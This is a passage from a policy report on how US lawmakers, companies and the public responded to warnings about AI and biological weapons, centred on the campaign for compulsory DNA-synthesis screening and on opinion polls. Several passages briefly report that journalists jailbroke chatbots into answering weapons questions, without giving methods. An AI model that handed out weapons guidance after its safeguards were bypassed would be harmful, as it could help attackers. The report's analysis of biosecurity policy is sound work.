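Google announced the clearest change, stricter refusals in its newest models, but did not say whether the newspaper's questions had prompted it. The company may have planned the change anyway.

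In May, OpenAI published a new framework for managing serious risks, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company has also offered up to $50,000 to people who find a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Neither company appears to have credited the article for these steps, and Anthropic gave a different reason for its wider restrictions on Claude Fable 5.

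No public letter or hearing record from Congress seems to cite the article. Legislators wrote many letters about AI in the following months, but gave other reasons. On 13 May, 35 members of the House asked the national cyber director for a plan to deal with the software flaws that AI was discovering. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), was mainly a response to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding such flaws.

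Two of the members' requests would still help with the problems in the Times case. They asked for rules on whether to publish sensitive AI findings, including biological ones, share them with vetted defenders or keep them within government. They also asked officials to identify any contracts that prevent evaluators from sharing results in time, which could include an agreement like Relman's.

News reports can prompt Congress to respond quickly. On 4 June, members wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about investigations linking ChatGPT and Gemini to shootings and suicides (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). Those reports involved people who had already died, whereas Dance's article was about possible deaths.

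In July, Office of Sen. Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced an inquiry to the White House science office, citing the June open letter on DNA orders. Later that month, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous AI models. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) linked the bill to a hacking incident. In August, the Office of Sen. Sanders expressed fear of biological weapons in a letter to the heads of AI companies, citing new research that it described as the first use of AI to create viruses.

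A bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas who had signed the May letter to the cyber director, came closer to the article's subject. A June draft of his office's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would cover models that could help people develop biological weapons. The available evidence does not connect this bill to the article either. Digi.no describes a gap that reporting rules could address. The Wall Street Journal found that hundreds of people had asked chatbots about dangerous biology, and although companies ban such users, no American law directly requires the companies to tell the authorities.

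The article may have influenced legislators indirectly. Fortune (2026) used it as background when reporting on the open letter to Congress in June, though it wrongly dated the article to that month. Congressional staff may also have read it without citing it. But the Congressional Research Service did not mention the article when it updated its briefing on AI and biosecurity in November, though it discussed the open letter and Anthropic's September report. It also noted that Congress had not passed a law giving regulators broad powers over AI. The White House's new policy on DNA orders put the duties on sellers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

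### Could the newspaper have published less?

A week before the article appeared, the House Homeland Security Committee and researchers from the Department of Homeland Security invited all House members to a closed briefing. Members could put their own questions to AI models, including foreign ones, whose safeguards had been bypassed, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Seeing the answers firsthand is more persuasive than reading a reporter's summary. The committee then publicised the event without printing the answers in its announcement.

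A closed briefing prevents voters from judging what legislators saw, and companies may feel less pressure to act. There is also no clear evidence that this briefing led to a law, but it shows that officials can see a convincing demonstration without newspaper readers receiving the same details.

Publicity also has limits. In October 2025, the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2025) described an NBC News investigation that found people could trick versions of ChatGPT and other models into giving detailed instructions for weapons. About six months later, The New York Times still got around ChatGPT's safeguards with a standard method. Companies may have fixed the specific faults NBC found, but the publicity had not solved the general problem.

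Dance could probably have put the same pressure on the companies with less detail. The strongest evidence of a fault was that chatbots on the market answered questions they should have refused, that common tricks still worked, and that independent experts considered some of the answers useful. Readers did not need to know how one chatbot suggested spreading an agent, or which industries it described as vulnerable. Those examples made the danger easier to imagine, but without the full transcripts, readers still had to trust the experts on whether the ideas would work.

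A more general article might have attracted fewer readers, and the companies could have dismissed it more easily. Dance could have replaced the vivid examples with the number of questions the scientists asked each company's chatbot, the number it answered, and the number of answers the seven experts considered useful. If he had repeated the questions two months later, readers would also have learned whether the companies had fixed anything.

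The companies could still provide part of that information. They have the transcripts or could ask for them, and they know when they changed their filters. If they published the dates they blocked each type of question, without describing the questions, outsiders could see whether any safeguards followed the newspaper's inquiries. Finding out whether the article gave anyone an idea for an attack would be much harder.

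## The campaign for compulsory DNA-synthesis screening

Campaigners for DNA-synthesis screening want the United States to make it compulsory for every company that sells made-to-order DNA. The New York Times, by contrast, described a danger without asking for any particular law.

By mid-November 2026 the campaign had partly succeeded. The White House had made screening a condition of federal research money, but Congress had not passed a law to cover everyone else. The main ideas in the White House policy predated ChatGPT by more than 15 years, so we can see roughly what the warnings about AI added.

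### How the voluntary checks began

In 2002 American scientists announced that they had built a working virus from its published genetic sequence and commercially available DNA. According to Epstein and colleagues, one of the scientists told The New York Times that they meant the study as a warning about terrorists. The result did not surprise specialists, but it changed the policy debate. Around the same time, after the anthrax letters, the company Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared DNA orders with the genomes of dangerous organisms. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that sellers screen every order.

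That December, Congress made the unauthorised synthesis of one especially dangerous virus a crime, with a sentence of 25 years to life, but it did not act on Church's proposal. The law defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered a much safer relative used as a vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an innocent order might help someone commit a serious felony. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the law.

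Seven companies formed a consortium in the summer of 2006 to agree on common checks and to lobby for better-drafted rules before anything bad happened. Journalists had just shown how easily they could order a fragment of a viral genome, and Epstein and colleagues think the companies probably took the story as a warning that a scandal could damage the whole industry. The consortium worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

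Competition over cost could also weaken voluntary standards. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper check with no human review. Critics said it was weaker than what many companies already did, and the manufacturers dropped it within months. That November five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still sets a common protocol for its members. The health department issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010.

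The advisers who wanted the 2004 law repealed also recommended in 2006 that federally funded researchers be required to buy from sellers that screen. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, argued that this would give companies a strong incentive to screen. The government took more than 17 years to adopt the advisers' recommendation.

### From advice to a condition of funding

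Officials started to review the 2010 guidance in 2018, let the work lapse, and started again in August 2020. The draft they published in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, already covered RNA, much shorter sequences and benchtop machines. The final version, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), set out voluntary "baseline standards" for the industry. Public alarm about chatbots therefore cannot explain most of what the guidance contained.

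Members of Congress introduced two screening bills on 18 and 21 July 2023, a few days before Dario Amodei warned the Senate about AI and biological weapons. However, one sponsor, Representative Anna Eshoo, had written to the White House about biosecurity risks from AI in October 2022. Her letter is the clearest sign that a sponsor of a screening bill was concerned about AI before the public demonstrations with chatbots.

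AI had more influence on the decision to make screening a condition of federal funding. President Biden ordered this in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) called screening an "effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. Earlier advisers had recommended the same condition without mentioning chatbots, but the government had not adopted it.

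The framework was to take effect in two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal funding would have to buy from sellers that met basic standards. Stricter checks, including on shorter sequences, would follow on 13 October 2026. Sellers only had to declare that they complied, because the responsible agencies had not produced technical standards and tests when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

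On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to begin, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. It gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and until November to produce a strategy for extending screening to research without federal money. The proposal therefore continued after the AI order that first gave it force had ended. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 again listed screening as a priority.

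Campaigners adjusted their language to the new government but hardly changed their request. In its July 2025 submission, ARI praised the administration's "decisive leadership" and presented screening as a way to protect American citizens and keep the country's advantage in biotechnology.

Officials missed both deadlines, and Epstein and colleagues found that some researchers no longer knew which rules applied. On 2 October 2026 a lawyer was still warning companies about the second stage of Biden's framework. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote that companies would have to identify sequences by what they do, and that the promised guidance had not appeared. Sellers were preparing for the deadline, although the government had apparently abandoned it without replacing it.

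### What the Senate bill would require

On 29 January 2026 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that make them, in the United States to screen its orders and check its customers, regardless of who was paying for the research.

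The commerce secretary would write the rules and decide which sequences companies must look for, with priority for those that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The bill has three further parts, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026):

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, would set up a "sandbox" where people could test biosecurity tools.
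- The government would review its existing powers over biosecurity and plan how to simplify oversight and close gaps.
- Agencies would have to start carrying out that plan as far as current law allows.

Williams reported that companies would also have to keep records that could help investigators later. *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, by Fleetwood, an opponent of the bill, quotes passages that allow fines of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation.

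The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. On 12 November 2026, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged the sponsors to combine it with a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unless this Congress enacts the bills in its last few weeks, they will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

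### The June letter and the November policy

In June 2026, more than four months after Cotton introduced his bill, technology executives and scientists published an open letter asking legislators for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The letter is therefore not evidence of his reasons for introducing the bill. Its purpose was to show the range of people who agreed. According to an account reposted by HEAL Security, supporters ranged from heads of major AI companies to AI sceptics, and people widely saw screening as "both pro-AI and pro-safety". The signatories stressed in the letter that they disagreed about AI policy in general.

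Senator Jon Ossoff cited the letter in his July inquiry, but it had not produced a law five months after it appeared.

On 5 November the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The policy requires checks and records, as the letter had asked, but only for purchases by people and organisations that receive federal life-science funding. Trump had ordered such a policy a year before anyone signed the letter. The signatories may have led officials to act sooner or be stricter, though no public evidence shows that they did.

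NTI says the new policy is stronger than Biden's in several ways. Researchers may buy only from certified sellers, which must use screening software that NIST has verified and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the software and the sellers instead of relying on their own declarations. Benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Suspicious orders will be reported directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

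| Measure | Who must comply | Enforcement | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department guidance, 2023 | Nobody | None, since it is advice | Researchers disagreed about whether it still applied |
| Biden framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Funding condition; sellers vouched for themselves | Replaced |
| Trump policy, 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Federal testing; loss of funding for up to five years | In full force from October 2027 |
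| Cotton and Klobuchar's bill, 2026 | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or the machines in the United States | Commerce Department rules; fines | Pending in the Senate |

The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure is a poor guide to how much of the risk falls outside the policy, because the isolated amateurs described in many warnings about chatbots are unlikely to have federal grants.

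The policy can stop such a person only if sellers also screen customers it does not cover. NTI writes that a certified seller must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, but also that nothing obliges a seller to screen private customers. The first statement presumably refers to purchases the policy covers. Many sellers may find it simpler to check everyone, but a company with no customers on federal grants has little reason to pay for any checks. Under the policy, officials should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI points out that it gives them no means of doing so.

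A later president could withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's framework, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress. NTI campaigns for a wider law and so has an interest in emphasising these weaknesses, but they are inherent in this kind of executive policy.

### How much did public opinion contribute?

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why screening has advanced. Mehta and Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the policy brief online in August, before the new policy appeared. They credit bipartisan concern about national security, industry support, and incidents that exposed weak controls, but do not list public opinion as a cause.

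They count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. The increase is real, but the count exaggerates how much the government did. The 18 include letters, reports, an announcement and two versions of the same bill. The only statute in their table is a 2022 California law on what state universities buy. They also leave out the health department's 2023 guidance, which was more important than many of the actions they include.

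To explain the increase, they borrow a theory from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when people recognise a problem at the same time as a workable solution is available and political conditions are favourable. On this account, the pandemic and AI drew attention to the problem, and twenty years of voluntary screening had produced a solution that officials could adopt. Intelligence agencies had also begun to say openly that other countries had biological weapons programmes, which gave both parties a reason to support screening.

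Kingdon counted the national mood among the political conditions, but Mehta and Hopkins describe those conditions in terms of official strategies, expert commissions and companies. Their choice may partly reflect their own position. Their centre promotes screening and runs a website listing sellers that said they met Biden's framework, so they know the specialists much better than the voters. They also do not test their explanation against an alternative, for example by interviewing legislators who decided not to support a bill.

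The government's actions fit their account quite well. Voters have most influence over Congress, which has not passed a law. Specialists and companies can work directly with the executive branch, which produced the 2023 guidance, the 2024 framework and the 2026 policy. If constituents had been pressing hard for screening, the bills would probably have made more progress. However, Mehta and Hopkins note that Congress has been passing unusually few laws of any kind, so its inaction does not prove that members were indifferent.

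Commercial interests explain some of the support. Gammack, who heads a company that already screens, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the checks cost money and delay orders, and that competitors that skip them may win the sale. A law would impose the same costs on those competitors. Supporting the bill is even easier for AI companies, because it would put the main duties on DNA sellers. These interests don't make the proposal a bad one, but companies give up less by asking for regulation when they already comply or when the rules apply to another industry.

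Public opinion may still have mattered indirectly. After the pandemic, politicians did not need to explain why a new disease could be disastrous, and they could support screening without much fear of losing votes. This would have made it easier to turn agreement among specialists into policy. Campaigners who try to alarm the public hope for a much stronger effect, but there is little sign that people have asked their representatives for DNA-synthesis screening, whatever they tell pollsters.

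Monrad and colleagues (2026) give a similar impression from inside the campaign in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written the day after the policy came out. They work at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security projects. They thanked "champions inside and outside of government", and most of the work they describe is building tools, drafting policy and hiring specialists.

### Louder warnings and fewer specialists

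White House staffing is evidence against the idea that more warnings lead to more action. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people there worked on biological security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The team shrank quickly after Trump returned in January 2025, and three former officials said that at times nobody was working on it full-time. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time researcher from RAND and two CIA employees with little experience in the field.

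Meanwhile, the warnings became more frequent and more authoritative. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In July OpenAI briefed the administration and invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss AI and biological defence. Officials were hearing directly from the companies when they missed their deadline for the screening policy, so they evidently did not lack information. Acting on a warning also requires someone in government who can judge it, negotiate with other agencies and write a rule.

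The former officials spoke anonymously. All had worked for Biden, some also for Trump, and they may have had reasons to criticise Trump's changes. The White House did not answer questions about staffing, but said it was strengthening a Biden policy that had been inadequate despite the many people who worked on it. The policy it eventually issued partly supports that claim, since it replaced sellers' own declarations with federal tests.

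The delay will still have left researchers and sellers with weaker rules, or none they could be sure of, for about two and a half years. The first stage of Biden's framework was due to begin in April 2025, and Trump's policy will not be fully in force until October 2027.

By August 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer had reported a series of briefings between OpenAI, the White House and about six agencies, and a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Two events seem to have contributed to these efforts. That spring, new models had proved able to break into computer networks, which made the administration more willing to oversee AI in general. An outbreak of Ebola in Africa had also led it to revive the pandemic office it had emptied. In both cases, officials were responding to something that had already happened, though the companies' predictions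 about biology may have helped them decide what to do next.

### Objections to compulsory screening

Some people think the danger is too small to justify a mandate. Epstein and colleagues describe a group who regard screening requirements as "largely performative", because universities already supervise the laboratories where researchers use synthetic DNA. Others have pointed out that a buyer would still need skill to turn DNA into a pathogen, and that there are other ways to obtain one. Supporters of a mandate reply that university oversight does not cover customers outside universities, and that AI may reduce the skill required.

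Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins, welcomed the voluntary guidance in 2010 and argued against anything stricter. She said a government database of dangerous sequences would cost a lot and soon fall behind the science. But in 2021 she testified in favour of a Maryland bill that would have made sellers obtain certification or pay daily fines. That was well before the alarm about chatbots, so at least one prominent expert had come to support a mandate for other reasons.

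A business group opposed the Maryland bill because it wanted federal rules instead of differing state ones, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. Gammack makes the same point about a California bill in 2026, but uses it to urge Congress to act. Companies that object to state laws may therefore support a national one. If Congress keeps delaying, though, state laws may be the only mandates available.

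Cost is a more practical objection. Software can compare sequences cheaply, but an expert has to investigate the sequences it flags, many of which turn out to be harmless. As DNA gets cheaper, the expert's time becomes a larger part of the price. A big company can spread this cost over many orders, so a mandate could drive out smaller competitors. Mehta and Hopkins recognise this risk, and want NIST to publish clear standards and the government to encourage independent screening services, so that small sellers need not build their own systems. Free software already exists, but someone still has to review difficult cases.

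Some scientists fear that rules on dangerous biology will obstruct ordinary research. The effect of screening will depend largely on which sequences count as dangerous. In 2024 the Biden administration narrowed its definition after scientists complained, excluding genes that come from a dangerous organism but do not contribute to disease. A narrower definition causes fewer false alarms but may miss sequences whose function nobody yet understands.

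Fleetwood objects to federal power itself, arguing that the bill would give the government permanent control over the genetic material needed to make both pandemic pathogens and the vaccines against them. The provisions he quotes are more limited. They require companies to screen for listed sequences, but do not give the government ownership of those sequences or ban their legitimate use. His concern that officials could keep extending the list is more reasonable, especially since the 2004 law showed that a careless definition can cover harmless work. The bill directs the commerce secretary to consult scientists and companies, but the secretary would have the final say.

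### What should the public know about the gaps?

The list of dangerous sequences could itself be an information hazard. Companies and scientists want to see it so they can apply the rules consistently and challenge mistakes. When the health department asked for comments on its draft, some people warned that a public list could help those who would misuse it. One free screening system tries to avoid this by encrypting both the orders and the database, so that neither side can read the other's information.

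In May 2024 Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 companies had agreed to supply DNA that the researchers had disguised and that should have raised an alarm if ordered openly. The industry consortium called the study misleading because, it said, the companies knew the orders were connected to prominent MIT laboratories and its members had screened them correctly. Even so, the result gave supporters of a mandate a striking number to show legislators.

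Legislators did not need to know how the researchers disguised the orders, or which companies passed or failed. Sentinel Bio has made withholding such details one of its four goals for 2030. It wants policies and public statements to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily tell which seller might let an order through. The other goals are that legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily, that more than 80% of companies screen, and that 90% of sellers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

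If 80% of companies screened and those companies caught 90% of dangerous orders, a company chosen at random would have a 72% chance of stopping one. Protection could be better in practice, because the largest companies already screen and receive more of the orders. Reporting also matters, because a refusal protects other sellers only if somebody tells the authorities. This is one reason to prefer Trump's policy, which includes direct reports to law enforcement, to a rule that only requires companies to refuse dangerous orders.

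Campaigners also have to decide how candid to be about the limits of their proposal. Monrad and colleagues admit that advances in laboratory methods and AI have made many current checks inadequate unless they are improved. They also say that screening may one day become less reliable than they had hoped, and that they would then give it a lower priority. This candour makes their case more credible, but it also gives Congress a reason not to fix today's methods in law, since companies could be left complying with checks that no longer worked. That is why NTI wants the government to review the rules every two years.

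### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain published its own guidance in October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023, with some additions. For example, it asks sellers to get customers to update their details every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, and Britain has no funding condition like the American one to enforce it.

The European Union's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 is much broader. It would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. Member states would audit the sellers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, so the EU could have a general mandate before the United States does. They attribute the difference mainly to Europe's greater willingness to regulate technology, and again do not mention public demand. They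 also say that contacts among officials helped the idea spread between countries.

An American or European mandate would also affect sellers elsewhere, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep their customers there. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate assumes the rules cover the whole American market, and the November policy does not.

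Such rules would still not reach many companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known sellers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Governments in many of their countries have not considered a mandate, so telling officials there about the problem might achieve more than another public warning in Washington.

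## What surveys show about public knowledge and demands

Specialists, companies and officials did most of the work on DNA-synthesis screening, and Congress has not yet written it into law. Some campaigners hope voters will press Congress to do so. In polls, most Americans agree that people could use AI to do serious harm, and most want the government to regulate AI. But few seem to think of biological weapons unless a pollster mentions them, and very few put AI among the issues they care about most.

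### Two polls that seem to disagree

In September 2025 the polling firm Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 American adults online for Demand Progress, a campaign group. In Demand Progress's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said that in the next few years AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", 17% said it could not and 20% were unsure. The question gave the examples of "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users".

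Someone who worried about blackmail or fraud but thought AI-made weapons were a fantasy could truthfully say yes, since the weapons and blackmail were only examples. The share who believed in the biological danger specifically was therefore probably lower than 63%. The word "could" also made it easy to agree.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic is a non-profit that wants the public to take more interest in AI, and its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) identifies the groups closest to taking political action. Of the areas of life they were asked about, respondents expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention over the next five years. The public therefore appears to expect AI to protect people from a danger that experts say it will increase.

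The label "pandemic prevention" probably explains much of this result, because it names a benefit. Asking people how AI would affect fire prevention would likewise reveal little about their fear of arson. Many respondents were probably thinking of vaccines and the last pandemic rather than a deliberate attack.

Many Americans expect AI to help medical research even though they don't expect it to be good for the country. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, but 57% expected it to help medical research, so at least 40% must have expected the medical benefit without expecting the national one. Opinion was more divided on health care, a closely related subject. Quinnipiac University Poll's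 *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of 1,397 adults surveyed that March, 45% thought AI would do more harm than good in health care and 43% thought the opposite.

The two surveys also asked different questions. Demand Progress asked whether a danger was possible, while Seismic asked about the overall effect. Someone who sees a small chance of an attack and a large chance of better vaccines would, without contradiction, say yes to the first and give a hopeful answer to the second.

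Pollsters have to mention both the benefits and the potential harms of AI to learn how people weigh them. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy organisation that describes its polling as independent, once did this for dual-use AI, including its use in medical research. *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* reports that voters did not think the benefits outweighed the potential harms.

None of these questions tested knowledge. A respondent could have answered all of them without having heard of a biological design tool or knowing that someone would still have to make the pathogen in a laboratory.

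### What people mention without a prompt

Open-ended questions can show what people already have in mind about AI. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April 2026. The first question was "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?" The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation, not biological weapons.

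*Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks* (MacKenzie) describes a Morning Consult survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that has pressed for a screening law. The survey polled more than 2,000 registered voters from 13 to 15 February, in a year the release does not state. National security came top of a list of AI issues for the administration to address, and 76% thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April 2026, in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. These surveys can't settle which worry is the greatest, because each pollster chose what to ask about.

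An official at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) responded to the February results by saying that Congress should do more against biological and chemical risks, among others. But voters who expect foreign actors to use AI for harm may be thinking of hacking or propaganda. ARI asked an even broader question in May 2026, when it polled 750 Republican voters on how concerned they were that foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm. Few people are likely to be unconcerned about all four groups, and the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) records 43% of respondents as very concerned and 40% as somewhat concerned.

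People can also consider a danger serious without giving it priority when they vote. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, about 2% both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI did not think it likely to end humanity, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs. This split is approximate because the figures are rounded.

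People worry about biological attacks even when AI is not the subject. Defend Forgotten America, a group that advocates for rural areas and small cities, surveyed 800 registered voters from 18 to 23 March 2026, during an American conflict with Iran. *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* (Lucas, 2026) reports that 29% were extremely concerned about bioterrorism, somewhat fewer than for terrorism in general (37%), nuclear weapons (35%) or cyberattacks (34%). Its headline figure was the 9% who thought the country extremely prepared for a biological threat, but another 44% thought it somewhat prepared, so a narrow majority had a fairly positive view of the country's preparedness.

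In the same poll, 86% of respondents supported federal investment in preparedness, but only 52% called it a high or top priority, and 41% supported it strongly. Only 14% thought the national stockpile of medicines was adequate, although very few voters can know what is in it.

Pollsters have usually treated AI and biology as separate subjects. *Additional data analysis results*, part of a 2019 report from GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, gives Americans' ratings of global risks from before ChatGPT. On average, they put the likelihood of harmful consequences at 45% for both AI and synthetic biology, well below the 68% for cyberattacks. The matching scores do not show that respondents connected the two dangers.

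### What people want the government to do

Support for regulation is much easier to find than people who have thought about biological weapons. Newspapers covered two of the most recent national polls. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports on a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, and *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports on one by Reuters and Ipsos. The Quinnipiac University Poll returned to the subject in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the AI Policy Institute commissioned a poll for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

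| Source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens, February–March 2026 | Has the government done too much or too little to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safeguards or no regulation of AI systems? | 78% safeguards, 8% no regulation |
| The Straits Times | 1,277 adults, September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
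| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationwide, published September 2026 | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Los Angeles Times | Adults nationwide, published October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Of these five questions, only the AI Policy Institute's mentioned biological weapons. It described safeguards that would "address extreme risks, including preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons" and from escaping human control. The alternative was to put all responsibility for illegal acts on users. Few people would choose this alternative after reading the description of the safeguards, and the question included no argument against them, such as cost or delay.

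The institute asked about federal oversight in seven other ways, and support was lower each time, between 59% and 71%. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has the full wording. One question described government tests of whether AI models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses", then gave arguments on both sides, and 59% were in favour. Another asked about a formal safety review, also with arguments on both sides but without naming any weapon, and 65% were in favour. Mentioning bioweapons therefore did not guarantee more support, but the questions differed in other ways, so the results don't show that it reduced support either. Three statements that named no weapon and came with no opposing argument got more support than any of these. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".

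The alternatives offered had a larger effect. A temporary ban on more powerful AI was chosen by 63% when the only other option was no regulation, but by only 21% when the alternative was mandatory safeguards. A campaigner who quoted only the first figure could claim a large majority for a ban that most people did not choose when offered a milder option.

A Demand Progress poll mentioned weapons in only one of the two positions it offered. It asked whether people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold companies liable, or whether Congress should protect the companies if their AI caused unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Liability was chosen by 59% and protection by 20%. The result might have been similar without the frightening example, but the poll can't show that.

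Results for small groups within these polls need even more caution, since someone planning a campaign for either young or old voters could find a poll to support it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. The Los Angeles Times reports the opposite, with more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. In Quinnipiac's March survey, concern hardly varied between most generations. The questions and recruitment methods differed. The institute used opt-in online panels, while Quinnipiac telephoned random numbers.

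The September Quinnipiac poll comes closest to separating misuse from other dangers. It found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. This suggests the public is receptive to warnings about misuse, though the 52% presumably includes people worried about war, surveillance and crime.

### Do warnings change people's minds?

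A poll cannot show whether a warning caused people's opinions. To test this, researchers would have to show a warning to a randomly chosen group and compare their opinions with those of people who had not seen it. No such experiment on AI and biological weapons appears to have been published, so the closest evidence concerns warnings about AI catastrophe in general.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a common complaint about such warnings through three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with over 10,000 participants in total according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. People who saw dramatic warnings remained very concerned about present harms. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that talk of engineered pandemics would distract the public from everyday problems. But CSET's objection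 was that officials might neglect older gaps in biosecurity, and officials have limited time and budgets even if the public can worry about several things at once. The finding also does not show whether a warning increases support for a law, or for how long.

Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, did measure support for regulation. A fearful message about AI catastrophe raised people's sense of danger the most. All the emotional messages increased support for regulation, but a hopeful one increased it more than a fearful one, apparently because it made people think regulation would work. If the same is true of biology, a warning that explains DNA-synthesis screening should build more support for screening than one that only describes a pandemic.

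Some campaigners doubt that catastrophe is a good subject for mobilising the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work for Seismic. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about human extinction came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction attracted "modest engagement", mainly from Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

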